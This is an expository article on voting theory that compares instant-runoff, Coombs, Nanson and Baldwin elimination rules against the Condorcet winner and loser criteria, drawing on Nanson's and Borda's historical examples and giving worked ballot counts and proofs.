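# Condorcet winners and Condorcet losers under instant-runoff, Nanson and Baldwin voting

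## Pairwise majorities, Borda scores and elimination rules

An elimination rule fills a single seat using ballots that rank the candidates in order of preference. Each round drops the weakest candidate or candidates, and the next round counts the same ballots as if those candidates had never stood, until one candidate remains. The most familiar elimination rule, instant-runoff voting (also called ranked-choice voting, the Alternative Vote or the Hare rule), drops the candidate with the fewest first places in each round. Coombs's rule drops the candidate with the most last places. Nanson's rule (1882) and Baldwin's rule (1926) measure weakness by a points score that the French naval engineer Jean-Charles de Borda proposed in 1770.

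These rules can produce different winners from the same ballots, so voting theorists compare them by which criteria they meet in every possible election. Two criteria concern majorities. The first requires a rule to elect any candidate who would beat every rival in a two-way vote. The second forbids electing a candidate who would lose every such vote.

### Ranked ballots and head-to-head contests

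A ranked ballot ranks every candidate, without ties. "ACB" stands for a ballot with A first, C second and B third, and "5 ACB" for five such ballots. Real voters often rank only one or two candidates, and a counting rule then needs extra instructions, but the basic theory assumes complete ballots. It also usually assumes, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* does, that voters rank sincerely.

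A voter's ranking shows how that voter would choose between any two candidates. One set of ballots can therefore decide any number of two-way votes or elimination rounds without voters returning to the polls. The mathematician Edward Nanson, in *Methods of the Second Class*, credited this observation to Borda's contemporary the Marquis de Condorcet. When Nanson was writing, France, Germany and Italy held runoffs as separate polls, at some expense. He noted that using a single set of ballots instead assumes only that voters do not change their minds between rounds.

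In a head-to-head contest between X and Y, the candidate ranked above the other on more ballots wins. The pairwise margin of X over Y is the number of ballots that rank X above Y minus the number that rank Y above X. Y's margin over X is the same number with the opposite sign.

A Condorcet winner beats every other candidate in a pairwise majority contest, and a Condorcet loser loses to every other candidate. An election has at most one Condorcet winner, since two would each have to beat the other, and at most one Condorcet loser for the same reason. A candidate with more than half of the first-place votes is always the Condorcet winner, but a Condorcet winner may have very few first-place votes. A voting rule is Condorcet-consistent if it elects the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. A rule meets the Condorcet loser criterion if it never elects a Condorcet loser.

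### The 12-voter example and Borda's complaint

Nanson, in an 1882 paper reprinted in *Parliamentary boundaries (Ireland)*, supposed that twelve electors give five votes to A, four to B and three to C. He added that B's four supporters may prefer C to A and that C's three may prefer B to A. When he turned to runoffs he also supposed that A's five supporters prefer C to B. The full ballots of this 12-voter example are then 5 ACB, 4 BCA and 3 CBA, with these head-to-head results:

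| Contest | Ballots on the winning side | Result | Winner's margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| C against B | 5 ACB, 3 CBA | C wins 8–4 | 4 |
| C against A | 4 BCA, 3 CBA | C wins 7–5 | 2 |
| B against A | 4 BCA, 3 CBA | B wins 7–5 | 2 |

C is the Condorcet winner and A the Condorcet loser. Plurality voting, in which each voter names one candidate and the one named most often wins, elects A and ranks C last, reversing the majority order. In Nanson's words, A wins "simply because he is opposed by two men, each better than himself". Nanson judged every method by what he called the fundamental condition, set out in *Methods of Election*, that a method must not be capable of a result "contrary to the wishes of the majority". Plurality fails this condition here by electing the Condorcet loser.

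The complaint was already more than a century old. Borda presented his ideas to the Paris Academy of Sciences in 1770 and published them in 1784 in the memoir *On elections by ballot*. In his example, 21 electors give A eight votes, B seven and C six. All thirteen who vote for B or C rank A last, so A would lose to either candidate 13–8 head to head, yet A wins the plurality vote. Borda compared B and C to two athletes who exhaust each other and then lose to a weaker third. He blamed the ballot, because a vote for B ranks B first but doesn't show how the voter ranks A and C, and that information would have revealed A's weakness.

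Modern authors still use this example, sometimes with different ballots. Borda's were 1 ABC, 7 ACB, 7 BCA and 6 CBA, which make C the Condorcet winner. *Condorcet-loser dominance among scoring rules* (Doi and Nakamura, 2026) uses 8 ABC, 7 BCA and 6 CBA, which make B the Condorcet winner. The first-place totals and A's two 13–8 defeats are the same in both. The paper also reports a calculation by Lepelley, Pierron and Valognes: with three candidates and 101 voters, plurality elects the Condorcet loser in 4.7 per cent of the elections that have one. This figure is an estimate from a model of how voters rank candidates, not a count of real cases.

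### Majority cycles and the Smith set

Some elections have no Condorcet winner. If three voters cast the ballots ABC, BCA and CAB, then A beats B 2–1, B beats C 2–1, and C beats A 2–1. The majority preferences form a cycle even though each voter's ranking is transitive. This is called a majority cycle, or Condorcet's paradox. Condorcet consistency doesn't restrict the outcome of such an election, because it only requires a rule to elect a Condorcet winner when there is one.

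The Smith set, which extends the idea to these cases, is the smallest non-empty group of candidates who each beat everyone outside the group head to head. *Properties of Preferential Election Rules* (Woodall, 1994) calls it the Condorcet top tier. If there is a Condorcet winner, the Smith set contains only that candidate. In the three-voter cycle it contains all three candidates. If a fourth candidate D is added at the bottom of every ballot, D loses 3–0 to each of the others and is therefore a Condorcet loser. The Smith set is still A, B and C, and there is still no Condorcet winner.

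The Smith set is the smallest group of candidates who each beat everyone outside the group. There is always exactly one. If two groups with this property each contained a candidate the other lacked, those two candidates would have to beat each other, which is impossible. So of any two such groups, one must lie inside the other, and the smallest lies inside all the rest.

A Condorcet loser can never belong to the Smith set. The loser could not be its only member, since a sole member must beat every other candidate. In a larger group, the remaining members would beat both the loser and everyone outside, so they would form a smaller group with the same property, but the Smith set is the smallest such group. A rule that always elects from the Smith set therefore meets both majority criteria.

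### Borda scores as counts of pairwise votes

Borda's remedy was to ask voters for full rankings and give points for position. A candidate's Borda score is the number of candidates ranked below them, summed over all ballots. With three candidates, a first place is worth 2 points, a second place 1 and a last place 0. Borda himself gave 3, 2 and 1, which adds the same amount to every candidate's total and so does not change any comparison.

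Borda justified equal steps between ranks by arguing that a ballot ABC gives no reason to think the voter places B nearer to A than to C, so the two gaps must count the same. This is an argument from ignorance, and a critic can answer that the gaps may well differ from voter to voter. Equal steps also make the Borda score a count of pairwise votes, a property that does not depend on Borda's argument.

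To see this, fix a candidate X and make a list of every instance in which some voter ranks X above some rival Y. Going through the list voter by voter, each ballot contributes the number of rivals below X, which is exactly the points X receives from it. Going through the same list rival by rival, each Y contributes the number of voters who prefer X to Y, which is X's vote in the head-to-head contest with Y. Both routes count the same list, so

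Borda score of X = X's votes against the first rival + X's votes against the second rival + … , over all rivals.

Borda proved this for three candidates by noting that a first place carries two pairwise votes, a second place one and a last place none. Nanson's version, in *Method Proposed*, regroups the terms. Writing ABC for the number of voters with that ballot, A's score is

2·ABC + 2·ACB + BAC + CAB = (ABC + ACB + CAB) + (ABC + ACB + BAC).

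The first bracket on the right contains everyone who prefers A to B, and the other bracket contains everyone who prefers A to C.

It is often easier to work with margins than with votes. Goto and Nakada (2026), in *Recursive Borda Aggregation*, define the centred Borda score of X as the sum of X's pairwise margins over all the other candidates. The link to the ordinary score takes one line. If n voters rank m candidates and X takes v votes against Y, then Y takes n − v, and X's margin is v − (n − v) = 2v − n. Adding this up over the m − 1 rivals gives

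centred score of X = 2 × (Borda score of X) − n(m − 1).

The candidates' centred scores sum to zero, because each contest adds a margin to one candidate's score and subtracts it from the other's. The average ordinary score is n(m − 1)/2, so a centred score is positive exactly when the ordinary score is above average. Ranking candidates by either score gives the same order.

In the 12-voter example the average is 12 × 2 / 2 = 12, and the scores come out as follows:

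| Candidate | Votes against A | Votes against B | Votes against C | Borda score | Centred score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 5 | 5 | 10 | −4 |
| B | 7 | – | 4 | 11 | −2 |
| C | 7 | 8 | – | 15 | +6 |

Eliminating a candidate doesn't change the votes or margins in contests between the remaining candidates, because each voter still ranks them in the same order. A Condorcet winner or Condorcet loser who survives a round therefore keeps that status. Borda scores do change, because they include votes won against the eliminated candidate. If A is eliminated in the 12-voter example, B and C each lose the seven votes they had won against A, so B's score falls to 4 and C's to 8.

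### Electing the highest Borda score in one round

The one-round Borda count elects the candidate with the highest score, and it never elects a Condorcet loser. A Condorcet loser has a negative margin against every rival, so its centred score is a sum of negative numbers. The centred scores of all the candidates add up to zero, so some other candidate must have a higher score. *Global Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives, State-Salient Decision Rules* (2025) gives the same proof in terms of the average score. Among rules that award points by position and elect the candidate with the highest total, only the Borda count has this guarantee.

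The Borda count can, however, reject a Condorcet winner. For example, three voters might rank the candidates ABC and two might rank them BCA. A then beats both B and C by 3–2. Adding each candidate's votes across its pairwise contests gives Borda scores of 3 + 3 = 6 for A, 2 + 5 = 7 for B and 2 + 0 = 2 for C, so B wins. Because the count adds up votes, a large win over a weak candidate can outweigh a narrow loss to a strong one. A's score is still above the average of 5, as a Condorcet winner's always is, and Nanson built his elimination rule on that fact.

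In this election A even has an outright majority of first places. Borda worked out how many first places guarantee a candidate a win under his scores. If there are m candidates and A has y first places out of n, the worst case for A is that everyone else ranks A last and B first, while A's own supporters rank B second. A's score is then y(m − 1) and B's is (n − y)(m − 1) + y(m − 2). A stays ahead only if y is greater than n(m − 1)/m, which means more than two-thirds of the voters with three candidates and more than three-quarters with four. With as many candidates as voters, A needs every first place. Borda offered these thresholds as a measure of how far to trust a plurality, but they also measure how large a majority the Borda count can overrule.

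No rule that adds up points for position in a single round is Condorcet-consistent, whatever points it uses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an election that Condorcet published in 1785, with 81 voters: 30 ABC, 1 ACB, 29 BAC, 10 BCA, 10 CAB and 1 CBA. A beats B 41–40 and C 60–21, so A is the Condorcet winner, but the Borda scores are 101 for A, 109 for B and 33 for C. A has 31 first places and 39 second places, B has 39 first and 31 second, and both have 11 last places. A can therefore outscore B only if a second place earns more than a first, which no sensible scale allows.

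The mathematician Donald Saari argues that B should win here, not A. He splits the electorate into groups. Ten ballots each of ABC, BCA and CAB form a perfect cycle, as do one each of ACB, CBA and BAC. Within each cycle every candidate holds every position equally often, so Saari treats these 33 ballots as a tie that should cancel out. The remaining 48 ballots, 20 ABC and 28 BAC, favour B. The arithmetic is right, and the disagreement is over whether to cancel the 33. Those voters prefer A to B by 21 to 12, and that margin of nine turns B's lead of eight among the other 48 into an overall lead of one for A. Cancelling their ballots disregards their preference between A and B because of where they place C. The opposing argument is based on stability, since A would beat either opponent if the other withdrew. The Condorcet criteria follow this second approach and judge candidates by such head-to-head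 contests.

### Which score to use, and how many candidates to drop

An elimination rule uses candidates' scores only to decide whom to eliminate. *Methods of the Second Class* contains the observation that makes this attractive. A Condorcet winner always wins a two-candidate runoff, so a three-candidate contest that ends in a runoff can fail to elect the Condorcet winner only by eliminating that candidate beforehand. The same holds with more candidates and more rounds. An elimination rule is therefore Condorcet-consistent exactly when it never eliminates a Condorcet winner.

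That depends first of all on the score. The 12-voter example gives three different pictures of the same ballots:

| Score in the first round | A | B | C | Weakest candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First places | 5 | 4 | 3 | C |
| Last places | 7 | 5 | 0 | A |
| Borda score | 10 | 11 | 15 | A |

Eliminating the candidate with the fewest first places removes the Condorcet winner in the first round. A, the Condorcet loser, has both the most last places and the lowest Borda score, but one election does not show that either measure always identifies the Condorcet loser.

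The designer must also decide how many candidates to eliminate per round. One-at-a-time elimination removes a single candidate and then recounts. Cut-off elimination removes everyone whose score is at or below a set level. In the 12-voter example with Borda scores, one-at-a-time elimination drops A and then recounts between B and C. A cut-off at the average score of 12 drops both A and B, which ends the count. C wins either way here, but the choice can change the result in other elections, because a candidate removed along with others might have done better in a recount.

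Baldwin's rule drops the candidate with the lowest Borda score, one at a time. Nanson's rule drops every candidate whose score is at or below the average, while the strict Nanson rule drops only those below it. All three use the same score, but Goto and Nakada note that they can elect different candidates. *Manipulation of Nanson's and Baldwin's Rules* (2011) and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy both describe Nanson's rule as removing candidates with less than the average score, but Nanson's own instruction in *Method Proposed* was to reject all who "have not more than the average", which also removes candidates exactly at the average.

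Each of these rules also needs a way to handle ties. If two candidates share the lowest score, a one-at-a-time rule can remove both, as in the Encyclopedia's definitions, or use a tie-break to choose which one to remove. The choice between these methods sometimes changes who wins.

### Criteria that compare two elections

The Condorcet criteria concern a single set of ballots. Woodall separates such properties from those that restrict how the result may change when the ballots change. Six criteria of this kind matter for elimination rules:

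- Monotonicity: moving the winner up on some ballots, with everything else as before, must not make that candidate lose, as *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency* (2025) explains it.
- Participation: an additional voter must never get a result that they like less than the one they would have had by staying at home.
- Reinforcement: a candidate who wins in each of two separate districts must also win when one count combines all the ballots (Woodall's name for this is convexity).
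- Clone independence: if every voter ranks a group of candidates next to one another, with no outsider in between, then removing one member of the group must change neither whether some member of it wins nor whether any particular outsider wins, a condition that *The incompatibility of the Condorcet winner and loser criteria with positive involvement* (2026) traces to Tideman's work of 1987.
- Reversal symmetry: if there is a single winner and every voter turns their ranking upside down, the winner must change.
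- Later-no-harm: a voter who adds further names below those already on the ballot must not thereby harm the chances of any candidate already listed.

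## Instant-runoff voting

Australia adopted instant-runoff voting for its House of Representatives in 1918, and Maine and Alaska use it in the United States. Edward Nanson called it Ware's method, after W. R. Ware of Harvard University, who appears to have been the first to propose it for actual use. Nanson's 1882 chapter on it, which the digitised pamphlet heads *Wake's Method* by a misprint, describes essentially the modern count:

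1. Each ballot counts as one vote for the highest-ranked candidate still standing.
2. If a candidate has more than half of the votes counted in that round, that candidate wins and the count stops.
3. Otherwise the candidate with the fewest votes goes out, and the next round treats every ballot as if that name had never been on it.

Nanson also gave a shortcut. If a candidate has more votes than all the lower-placed candidates combined, the returning officer may exclude all of those lower candidates at once. This cannot change the result, because none of the lower candidates can hold more than their combined total, however votes transfer among them, so each would be excluded before the candidate above them.

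*Can ranked-choice voting elect the least popular candidate?* (McCune and Wilson, 2026) illustrates the count with 19 voters: 6 ABC, 8 BCA, 4 CAB and 1 CBA. B has 8 first places, A has 6 and C has 5, so nobody has the ten votes needed for a majority and C is eliminated. Four of C's ballots pass to A and one to B, so A wins 10–9, whereas plurality voting would have elected B.

### The two-round runoff

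Nanson presented Ware's method as an extension of the French system of double elections. In that system, each elector votes for one candidate, and if nobody has a majority, the top two compete in a second poll. According to the Mathematical Association of America, some local assemblies used this system during the French Revolution to choose their delegates to the First National Convention.

Ware's method replaces the French system's second poll with ranked ballots and eliminates candidates one at a time, rather than all but the top two at once. The contingent vote, which Queensland used from 1893 to 1942, also uses ranked ballots but eliminates all but the top two candidates together. With three candidates, the contingent vote and instant runoff are the same rule.

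With more than three candidates, instant runoff and a top-two runoff can elect different people. Suppose that P, Q and R belong to one party and S and T to another, and that 51 of 100 voters rank P, Q and R above S and T. The first-place votes are 18 for P, 17 for Q, 16 for R, 25 for S and 24 for T. A top-two runoff keeps only S and T, so the party with 49 voters wins. Instant runoff drops R first, and R's 16 ballots pass to P and Q. All 51 ballots stay with their party as long as it has a candidate left, so P or Q wins.

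Nanson knew of this weakness. In *Methods of the Second Class* he recommended the French system for party contests only if neither side ran too many candidates, and thought it entirely unsuitable for a contest between three distinct parties. He advised reformers to go directly to Ware's method, which would take the returning officer a little more work and give much more trustworthy results.

### Why a Condorcet loser cannot win

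Instant runoff never elects a Condorcet loser. The same is true of any rule that removes one candidate at a time and decides between the last two by majority. A Condorcet loser who is removed before the final contest cannot win, and one who reaches it loses, because eliminations do not change head-to-head results.

This last-contest argument holds however the rule chooses whom to remove, whether by first places, last places, Borda scores or drawing lots. Even a rule that removed the most popular candidate in each round would meet the Condorcet loser criterion, as long as it ended with a majority vote between two candidates. Meeting the criterion is therefore weak evidence that a rule eliminates candidates sensibly.

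The argument also applies to the contingent vote with complete rankings, because that method ends in a contest between two candidates. It holds for a runoff with separate polls only if the same people vote in both and keep the same preferences. Nanson pointed out that some electors who vote in the first poll may not vote in the second.

Instant runoff often stops before only two candidates remain, because a candidate, X, already has more than half of the votes. Stopping early saves work and elects the same candidate as a full count. A ballot stays with its candidate until that candidate is eliminated, so X's total cannot fall in later rounds. The other candidates together hold less than half of the votes, so X can never have the fewest. X would therefore reach the final round and win if the count continued.

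McCune and Wilson note that under some definitions of instant runoff, a tie during the eliminations can let a Condorcet loser win. For example, if four voters rank the candidates ABC, three rank them BCA and three rank them CBA, A loses to both B and C by 6–4, making it the Condorcet loser. B and C tie for the fewest first places, so A wins if the rule eliminates everyone tied for last place. If officials instead draw lots to eliminate either B or C, the remaining one beats A 6–4.

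### How a Condorcet winner goes out

A Condorcet loser cannot win under instant-runoff voting because it would lose the last contest, but a Condorcet winner can be eliminated before then. In the 12-voter example (5 ACB, 4 BCA, 3 CBA), the Condorcet winner C is eliminated first. C's three ballots pass to B, who beats A 7–5. Nanson argued that A should be excluded instead, in which case C would beat B 8–4.

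Condorcet had raised the objection almost a century earlier in *Essai sur la constitution et les fonctions des assemblées provinciales* (1788), where the method is mentioned, in Nanson's words, "only to be condemned". He argued that with more than three candidates, the majority's true choice may get no votes in the first round.

The restriction to more than three candidates is correct, because a Condorcet winner among three must have at least one first place. If only A, B and C stand and B has no first places, then A or C has at least half of them, and B cannot beat that candidate head to head. With four candidates, three voters can cast the ballots ABCD, CBDA and DBAC. B then beats every rival 2–1 but has no first places, so instant runoff removes B immediately.

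Nanson imagined an election with candidates A, B, C and so on to R, in which the electors as a whole prefer each candidate to everyone later in the list. Under the single vote, R may win. Under Ware's method, candidates A to P may be eliminated in turn, leaving Q to beat R. Ware's method cannot return the worst candidate, but "it may return the next worst".

An election with 100 voters and four candidates shows this happening: 5 ABCD, 10 BACD, 41 CABD and 44 DABC. The majority order is A, B, C, D. A beats B 90–10, C 59–41 and D 56–44. B beats C 59–41 and D 56–44, and C beats D 56–44. The count runs as follows:

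| Candidate | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | out | – |
| B | 10 | 15 | out |
| C | 41 | 41 | 56 |
| D | 44 | 44 | 44 |

A is eliminated with five votes despite being the Condorcet winner. A's ballots pass to B, who still has the fewest votes and is eliminated next. C then wins by beating D, the only candidate C could beat.

More candidates can make the result worse. Suppose six candidates A to F have 1, 2, 4, 8, 41 and 44 first places, and every ballot lists the remaining candidates in alphabetical order. A is eliminated first, and A's vote goes to B, who then has 3 votes against C's 4. B is eliminated next, which gives C 7 votes against D's 8. After C and D are eliminated in turn, E beats F 56–44. The majority order is A, B, C, D, E, F, so instant runoff elected the fifth best of six. With enough voters, the same doubling of first places leads instant runoff to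 elect the second-worst candidate from a list of any length.

### The Smith set and majority groups

The Smith set in the four-candidate example contains only A, so instant runoff can elect a candidate from outside the Smith set. However, it always elects a member of any group that meets a stricter condition: more than half of the voters rank every member above everyone outside the group, though they may disagree about the order within it. Voting theorists call this guarantee mutual majority.

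This is because each of that majority's ballots counts for a member of the group as long as any member remains. If only one member remained, that candidate would hold all of those ballots, more than half of the total, and would win. The count can therefore never eliminate the last member of the group.

In the four-candidate example, 56 voters rank A, B and C above D. Instant runoff must therefore elect one of those three, but the property allows it to choose C, even though A and B both beat C. No smaller group has the required support, since only 15 voters rank both A and B above the other two. Each member of a majority group beats everyone outside it, so the Smith set always lies inside the group. Instant runoff guarantees a winner from the majority group but not from the Smith set, which would be a stronger guarantee.

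Mutual majority explains Nanson's remark that in party contests "the strongest party is sure to win" however many candidates it puts up. This is true if the party's supporters form a majority and rank all its candidates above everyone else, but a party that is only the largest of several can lose. In the 19-voter election, B has the most first-place votes but loses because most of C's supporters prefer A to B.

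Nanson also claimed that the French system could not give a wrong result in a party contest with at most two candidates on each side. His own 12-voter example shows that this can be true only of which party wins. If B and C are the two candidates of a party with seven supporters, and A is the candidate of a party with five, the right party wins the seat, but B takes it instead of C, a result Nanson called erroneous.

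### Other kinds of weak winner

A candidate can be weak without being a Condorcet loser. In the 19-voter election, the winner, A, has the lowest Borda score (16, against 18 for C and 23 for B) and the most last places (9 out of 19). The last-contest argument does not rule out A, because the majorities form a cycle: A beats B 10–9, B beats C 14–5, and C beats A 13–6.

McCune and Wilson used two standard models to calculate how often such results occur with three candidates, complete ballots and a very large electorate. In the impartial culture model, each voter picks one of the six rankings at random. The impartial anonymous culture model instead assumes that every possible division of the voters among those rankings is equally likely.

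| The instant-runoff winner has … | Impartial anonymous culture | Impartial culture |
|---|---|---|
| the lowest Borda score | 1.78% | 2.81% |
| the most last places | 6.38% | 7.18% |

Random voting produces unusually close elections, and the authors treat the impartial culture figures as close to a worst case. They also simulated elections in which voters and candidates have positions in a political space and voters prefer nearby candidates. In some of these models, the candidate with the greatest total distance from the voters won more than 20 per cent of the time, though figures that high were rare. In a large set of real elections from Australia, Scotland and the United States, winners who were weak by any of their measures were uncommon.

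If all voters agree on which of three candidates is on the left, in the middle and on the right, and each ranks all three accordingly, instant runoff cannot elect the candidate with the most last places. No voter puts the middle candidate last, so the left and right candidates share all the last places. If one of them has more than the other, that candidate is last on more than half of the ballots and therefore loses to both rivals. That candidate is a Condorcet loser, and the last-contest argument shows that instant runoff cannot elect one.

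### Exhausted ballots and limits on ranking

The proofs so far assume, as Nanson did in *Methods of the Third Class*, that each voter ranks all the candidates. Many modern elections let voters rank fewer. McCune and Wilson took 35 per cent as a typical share of voters in American ranked-choice elections who rank only one candidate when three are in contention. Once all the candidates ranked on a ballot have been eliminated, the ballot is exhausted and plays no further part in the count.

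The winner then needs a majority only of the ballots that remain. *Ballot Exhaustion in Multiwinner Single Transferable Vote Elections* (2026) lists three concerns: the winner may not have a majority of all the votes cast, voters whose ballots are exhausted lose their influence over the outcome, and a different candidate might have won if those voters had been counted in the final round. Burnett and Kogan examined four local elections in the United States in 2015 and found that between 9.6 and 27.1 per cent of ballots dropped out of the count. None of the four winners had a majority of the votes cast in the first round.

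Falling short of that majority does not make a winner a Condorcet loser, but this conclusion depends on how to interpret the names a voter leaves off. Nanson argued in *Incomplete Voting Papers* that electors who could have stated a preference and did not may fairly be taken to have none. He was discussing his own points method, but the same reasoning applies here. A ballot that names neither of the last two candidates expresses no preference between them, so leaving it out does not change the margin of their head-to-head contest. A candidate who loses every such contest on the ballots as cast therefore cannot win. Stopping the count early also remains safe, because a candidate with more than half of the votes in a round keeps them in later rounds, and exhaustion can only reduce the opponents' totals.

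Nanson's reasoning fails when the ballot has too few spaces, because voters may be unable to record their preference between the last two remaining candidates. Suppose 100 voters have these full preferences: 40 LABC, 31 ABCL, 15 BCAL and 14 CBAL. L loses to every other candidate 60–40. With complete ballots, C is eliminated first and B second, and A beats L 60–40.

Now suppose each voter may rank only two candidates. C is still eliminated first and B second, when B has 29 votes to A's 31. But the 29 ballots that ranked B or C first name only those two candidates, so they are exhausted. L, the Condorcet loser, then wins the seat by beating A 40–31.

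The supplementary vote has this defect. London used it to elect its mayor until the Elections Act 2022 replaced it with plurality voting. Voters marked a first and a second choice, and all but the top two candidates were eliminated together. On the ballots above, L and A lead the first count, 29 ballots name neither of them, and L again wins 40–31.

Sri Lanka elects its president by a contingent vote in which voters may rank up to three candidates. With four candidates, three names fix a complete ranking, because the unnamed candidate must come last. Adding a fifth candidate, D, makes it possible for a Condorcet loser to win. Suppose 40 voters still rank L first and 31 still rank A first and L last, while the other 29 cast 10 BCD, 10 CDB and 9 DBC ballots. If all 29 would have ranked A fourth and L fifth, L loses to every rival 60–40 but beats A 40–31 in the final count, because those 29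 ballots name neither finalist.

Both systems fail the Condorcet loser criterion because they limit how many candidates a voter can rank. With complete rankings, the contingent vote meets the criterion. A limit that leaves at most one candidate unranked does not cause this failure. If it leaves two or more unranked, some ballots may rank neither of the last two candidates, and a Condorcet loser can win, as in these elections.

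The number of candidates voters may rank can also affect ordinary results. *Ballot Length in Instant Runoff Voting* (2022) cut the ballots from 168 real elections to various lengths and found that shorter ballots could have changed the winner in a quarter of the elections. This figure includes any change of winner, so it does not show how many of the new winners were Condorcet losers.

Elections to the Australian House of Representatives avoid exhausted ballots by requiring voters to number every candidate, so the last-contest argument applies in full to the rankings on the ballots. However, some voters fill in the lower places at random or number the candidates in the order listed, so their rankings do not always reflect their preferences.

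### Nanson's defence of the method

Nanson rejected Ware's method as a way of finding the best candidate, but he called it a great improvement on the single vote, workable in elections of any size, and extremely suitable for political elections because of its simplicity. The Senate of the University of Melbourne had recently adopted it.

He also considered it a great advantage of the method that a shrewd voter cannot help a favourite by ranking a strong rival last. A ballot counts for the favourite until the favourite is eliminated, and the order of the names below has no effect before then. For the same reason, instant runoff satisfies the later-no-harm criterion.

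This protection does not extend to voters who stop ranking their favourite first. In the 12-voter example, A's five supporters rank C second and B last, and B wins if everyone votes honestly. If two of them rank C first instead, the first-place totals become 3 for A, 4 for B and 5 for C. A is eliminated, the three remaining ACB ballots transfer to C, and C beats B 8–4, so those two voters get their second choice instead of their last.

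## Elimination by last places and other position scores

Coombs's rule eliminates the candidate with the most last places in each round. It is named after the psychologist Clyde Coombs, who described it in 1964, but Nanson already knew it as the Venetian method. According to *Eliminating the Weakest Link* (Davies, Narodytska and Walsh, 2012), the television games Survivor and The Weakest Link work the same way up to the final round, except that the players cast new votes in each round.

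In the 12-voter example, Coombs's rule eliminates A first, and the Condorcet winner, C, then beats B. Lederer, in *Characterizations of Sequential Scoring Rules in Rank Aggregation*, uses the same ballots and ranks the candidates in reverse order of elimination. Coombs's rule gives the majority order, C, B, A, while instant runoff gives B, A, C, putting the Condorcet winner last.

### Stopping at a majority of first places

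Authors disagree about when the count ends. Lederer eliminates candidates until one remains, as do Freeman, Brill and Conitzer (2014) in *On the Axiomatic Characterization of Runoff Voting Rules*. Davies and colleagues reserve the name Coombs's rule for a version that stops as soon as a candidate has more than half of the first places.

When candidates are eliminated by last places, stopping the count once someone has a majority of first places can change the winner, whereas under instant runoff it only shortens the count. Suppose seven voters cast 2 ABC, 2 ACB, 2 BCA and 1 CBA. A has four first places and wins at once if the count stops at a majority. Without that stop, A is eliminated first, with three last places to two each for B and C, and B then beats C 4–3.

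So the version without a stop can reject a candidate whom most voters rank first. But if more than half of the voters cast identical ballots, it always reproduces their ranking. The candidate at the bottom of those ballots has more than half of the last places and goes out first, then the next candidate up, and so on until the majority's favourite is left. Freeman and colleagues proved that no other one-at-a-time elimination by position scores has this guarantee. In the seven-voter election, A's four supporters disagree about B and C, so the guarantee does not apply.

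Both versions meet the Condorcet loser criterion. The last-contest argument applies directly to the version without a stop. In the version with a stop, a candidate who wins early has a majority of first places and so beats every remaining candidate.

### A Condorcet winner with many last places

Neither version is Condorcet-consistent. Suppose 100 voters cast 22 ABC, 23 ACB, 8 BAC, 7 CAB, 20 BCA and 20 CBA. A beats B 52–48 and C 53–47, so A is the Condorcet winner.

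| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First places | 45 | 28 | 27 |
| Last places | 40 | 30 | 30 |
| Borda score | 105 | 98 | 97 |

No candidate has a majority of first places, so the majority stopping rule does not apply. A has the most last places and is eliminated. B and C then tie 50–50, and a tie-break decides the winner. A is the most divisive candidate, with the most first places and the most last places, but Coombs's rule uses only last places to decide whom to eliminate.

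On these ballots, instant runoff eliminates C and then elects A, who beats B 52–48. The 12-voter example reverses which rule elects the Condorcet winner, so neither rule elects that candidate in every election where the other does.

Coombs's rule reliably elects the Condorcet winner when preferences are single-peaked. Preferences are single-peaked if the candidates can be ordered from left to right so that each voter likes candidates less the further they are from the voter's favourite in either direction. Every voter then ranks one of the two end candidates last, so a Condorcet winner who stands between two others has no last places and cannot be eliminated.

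A Condorcet winner who stands at an end, say the left end, beats the neighbouring candidate head to head. Only voters who rank the Condorcet winner first prefer that candidate to the neighbour, so more than half of the voters rank the Condorcet winner first. All these voters rank the right-end candidate last, so the right-end candidate is eliminated. The same reasoning holds in every later round, so the Condorcet winner wins the election.

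The 12-voter example is single-peaked, with C between A and B, and instant runoff still eliminates C. The 100-voter election is not single-peaked, because each of the three candidates is last on some ballots.

Coombs's rule also has a practical difficulty because it depends on which candidates voters rank last. If a voter names only one of five candidates, the rule needs an extra instruction to decide who gets that ballot's last place. Voters who number their lower places at random can also decide who is eliminated first.

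### Smith's theorem for three candidates

A position score gives a candidate fixed points for each place on a ballot. Counts of first places and counts of last places are both position scores. Adding a constant to the points for every place, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, does not change the order of the totals, so with three candidates any scale that gives more points for a first place than for a last place can be written as 1, s, 0, where s lies between 0 and 1. When s = 0, the score counts first places and gives instant runoff. When s = 1, it gives Coombs's rule without a stop, because the candidate with the most last places has the lowest total. Borda scores correspond to s = ½.

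Smith showed in *Aggregation of Preferences with Variable Electorate* (1973) that, among rules that repeatedly drop the candidate with the lowest position score, only those using Borda scores always elect the Condorcet winner. Goto and Nakada cite this theorem as a reason to base elimination rules on Borda scores.

For three candidates, two families of elections prove that every other value of s fails. In both families, k is a whole number and A is the Condorcet winner by a single vote.

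| | s below ½ | s above ½ |
|---|---|---|
| Ballots | k BAC, k CAB, 1 ABC | k each of ABC, ACB, BCA and CBA, plus 1 more ABC |
| A against B, and A against C | k + 1 to k | 2k + 1 to 2k |
| A's score | 2ks + 1 | 2k + 1 |
| B's score | k + s | k + (2k + 1)s |
| C's score | k | k + 2ks |
| A has the lowest score when | k(1 − 2s) > 1 | k(2s − 1) > 1 |

If s is below ½, then 1 − 2s is positive, and if s is above ½, then 2s − 1 is positive. In either case, a large enough k gives A the lowest score, so the rule eliminates A, the Condorcet winner, in the first round.

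The large blocks of ballots explain why. One BAC ballot and one CAB ballot together leave A tied with each rival head to head, but give A 2s points and each rival 1, so every such pair puts A further behind if s is below ½. One ballot each of ABC, ACB, BCA and CBA also leaves A tied with each rival head to head, but gives A 2 points and each rival 1 + 2s, so A falls behind if s is above ½. If s = ½, both blocks give all three candidates equal points, and the one extra ABC ballot decides both the scores and the majorities.

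Small elections are enough for examples at the two extremes, s = 0 and s = 1. With s = 0 and k = 2, five voters cast 2 BAC, 2 CAB and 1 ABC. Instant runoff drops A, who has one first place, while B and C have two each. With s = 1 and k = 2, nine voters cast 3 ABC, 2 ACB, 2 BCA and 2 CBA. Coombs's rule without a stop drops A, who has four last places, while C has three and B has two.

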